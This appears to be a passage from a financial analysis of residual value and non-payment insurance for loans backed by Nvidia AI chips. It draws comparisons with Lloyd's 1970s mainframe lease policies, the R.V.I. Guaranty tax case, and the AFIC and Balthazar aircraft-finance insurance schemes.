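Lloyd's had banned its members from writing financial guarantees since 1936. They could not sell a policy that paid simply because a business venture failed or its income fell short. The computer policies were allowed because a specific event, the end of a lease, triggered them. Some newspapers later argued that Lloyd's had in effect guaranteed the price of computers.

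The US Tax Court considered a similar objection in *R.V.I. Guaranty v. Commissioner* in 2015. R.V.I. sold policies to owners of leased cars, commercial equipment and property. It paid if an asset was worth much less than expected when its lease ended. The tax authority argued that R.V.I. was covering an investment risk, the ordinary chance that an asset falls in price, and should not be taxed as an insurer. Insurers can spread premium income over the years a policy covers, so R.V.I. would have had to pay tax sooner if it lost that status.

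The court ruled that the policies were insurance. The owners had passed a real risk of loss to R.V.I., which had spread it over many assets of different kinds, with leases that ended at different times. State regulators treated the policies as insurance, and the court found them similar to mortgage insurance, which also depends partly on market prices.

The ruling should help companies that sell residual value insurance on AI chips, but their position is weaker than R.V.I.'s. A recession might hurt cars and offices in different years, while a new Nvidia chip could lower the value of all the older chips in a pool at once. A tax authority could then argue that the insurer had not spread its risk enough. Credit insurance is less open to the objection that it covers an investment risk, because it pays only if a borrower defaults.

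### How insurers cover loans on aircraft

Many airlines used to rely on government export credit agencies, which promised to repay banks if an airline defaulted on a loan for a new plane. In 2015 the American agency, the Export-Import Bank, lost the power to approve deals above $10 million because too many seats on its board were vacant. The next year, the British, French and German agencies suspended support for Airbus sales over the company's use of middlemen, as Trade Treasury Payments' *Prologue* recounts.

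Private insurers filled part of the gap. In June 2017 the broker Marsh launched the Aircraft Finance Insurance Consortium (AFIC), developed with Boeing. Insurance Journal (2017) lists the insurers as Allianz, AXIS Capital, Fidelis and Sompo International. By October 2020 each was taking a quarter of the risk, according to Marsh's *Aircraft Finance Insurance Consortium (AFIC) Non-Payment Insurance* (2020). Marsh and Airbus followed in 2018 with a similar scheme called Balthazar, whose first insurers included Liberty, SCOR and XL Catlin (now part of AXA).

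A lender can claim when an airline misses a payment. The insurers pay the missed instalment in full and then the later ones on schedule, usually for 18 to 36 months or until the aircraft is sold. They then repay what is still owed. Hogan Lovells' *Non-payment insurance supported aircraft financing* explains that the loans typically cover up to 85% of the aircraft's value and last 10 or 12 years. The insurance usually covers the whole loan, so the lender bears none of the loss.

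Unlike the structure Nvidia discussed, the aircraft policies start paying before the lender has sold the collateral, which helps them meet bank capital rules. Insurers of AI chips could copy this, but they could not wait as long to sell the chips. Chips that lose a third of their value each year would lose 46% in 18 months and 70% in 36 months.

The aircraft policies also give lenders more certainty than the Lloyd's policies did. Insurers cannot cancel them, and AFIC's insurers cannot refuse a claim on the grounds that the airline gave false information. In return, the insurers assess each airline themselves, and in AFIC's case their lawyers draft the loan documents. If an airline has several insured aircraft, the insurers can usually use any surplus from selling one to reduce their loss on another. A neocloud's insurers could ask for the same right, although there might be no surplus in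 a slump.

An airline pays the whole premium at the start and normally adds it to the loan. Insurers do not usually refund it if the airline repays early. A neocloud would have to be fairly sure it wanted to keep its chips for the full term.

Both schemes are small beside the market for chip-backed loans. AFIC had covered almost $6 billion of financing for 71 aircraft by July 2021 (ABL Aviation, *The rise of insurance-backed funding*, 2021). Balthazar had reached $5.6 billion across 82 deals by January 2026 (Aufort, *Balthazar Finance*, 2026). CoreWeave's loan of March 2026 alone was for $8.5 billion. AXA XL, one of Balthazar's main insurers, covers up to $150 million per deal, and it would take 57 insurers at that limit to cover CoreWeave's entire loan.

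### The grounded planes and the pandemic

In March 2019 regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and American regulators did not let it fly again for 20 months. When it was grounded, the model made up about half of the aircraft in AFIC's portfolio. Bob Morin, who led AFIC's deals at Marsh, said the grounding meant less new business but that its effects on airlines "did not directly flow through to AFIC".

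The policies covered missed payments, and airlines could keep paying with income from their other planes. Residual value insurance might have paid out on the same aircraft if it had come due during the grounding. This supports Nvidia's interest in a policy that pays only after a default. But a subsidiary that owns only AI chips has no other income to pay its debts if those chips stop earning money.

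AFIC's results during the pandemic are less clear. The Insurer's *Aviation insurers face losses from Marsh's Boeing financing consortium* reported that its four insurers could face mounting losses. Norwegian Air Shuttle, which had used the scheme, sought court protection from its creditors in November 2020. No total for AFIC's claims appears to be public, so its survival does not show that the insurance was profitable.

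The evidence for Balthazar is better. After the worst of the pandemic, Alex Paton of Liberty wrote in *The tipping point in the evolution of the aviation industry* that none of Balthazar's loans, then worth $1.75 billion, had defaulted. Trade Treasury Payments also says it honoured every commitment. This seems to refer to promises to insure new loans, because without defaults there would have been no claims to pay.

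Balthazar's insurers chose their customers carefully, concentrating during the pandemic on state-owned airlines and national carriers. Many governments gave airlines money to keep them in business. Neoclouds can't count on a similar rescue, even from Nvidia.

ABL Aviation reports that the pandemic also made it harder to find new insurers for aircraft loans. A lender that waits for a slump before buying insurance on AI chips might likewise be unable to find an insurer.

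### Mainframes, aircraft and AI chips compared

| | IBM mainframes in the 1970s | Large passenger aircraft | Nvidia's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | Leasing companies planned for about seven years | Often more than 20 years | Some have worked for eight or nine years |
| Pace of replacement | Several new models in about six years | New generations many years apart | About one generation a year |
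| Number of makers | IBM dominated, with a few compatible rivals | Boeing and Airbus make about 95% | Nvidia dominates, with several rivals |
| Resale market | Active, but prices collapsed | Worldwide, with specialist dealers | Young, with few sales of whole clusters |
| Price history | The 370/168 lost over 90% in about six years | Gradual decline, with sharp falls in crises | A100 down about three quarters in six years, B200 above its launch price |
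| Maker's influence over value | Very strong | Moderate | Very strong |

Lenders usually want chip-backed loans repaid within about five years. Some insured aircraft loans run for 10 or 12 years and leave a large payment until the end, because the plane should still be worth a good deal by then.

Old aircraft also lose much less value than old chips when new models arrive. Aufort writes that new aircraft can be up to 20% more efficient than those they replace, and airlines had a record 17,000 aircraft on order at the start of 2026. An airline that cannot get a new plane for years has good reason to keep or buy an old one. A similar shortage has supported the value of chips, but Nvidia can increase supply and improve its product much faster than Boeing or Airbus can.

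A lender can fly a repossessed aircraft to a customer in another country, if the courts let the aircraft leave. The Cape Town Convention, an international treaty, makes repossession easier in countries that have joined it. Chips are easy to ship, but fewer customers can house them or legally buy them.

Chip loans most resemble aircraft loans in how a policy could work. Both finance expensive equipment that another customer can use, and insurers can pay out when a borrower misses an instalment. But Balthazar's record of no defaults is weak evidence of how often neoclouds would default or what their chips would then be worth.

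Mainframes are a better guide to how a manufacturer can affect the value of insured equipment. IBM could reduce the value of thousands of insured computers by announcing a better one, and sometimes the expectation of an announcement was enough. Later in the 1980s, prices of IBM's 3380 disk drives were already weak when buyers began to expect a version with three times the storage. Wiener reported in *Leasing the balloon that's about to burst* that many leases were worth less than the loans behind them. Nvidia can lower the value of its existing chips in the same way, and its roughly annual releases give customers a regular reason to wait.

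The comparison with mainframes is weaker because companies could replace an IBM 370 with a 4300 that needed less power and cooling, while many older data halls cannot hold Nvidia's large new racks. The owners of those halls may therefore keep renting out old chips for longer than mainframe customers kept their computers.

The balance on a chip-backed loan also falls faster than it did on a typical computer deal of the 1970s. If a neocloud borrowed $75 million and repaid it in equal amounts over seven years, it would still owe $32 million after four years, when many of the insured mainframe customers could end their leases. On the five-year example loan, it would owe $15 million. A collapse like the one in 1979 would therefore cost the lender and its insurer less if it came late in the loan, but the repayments would give them little protection in the first two years.
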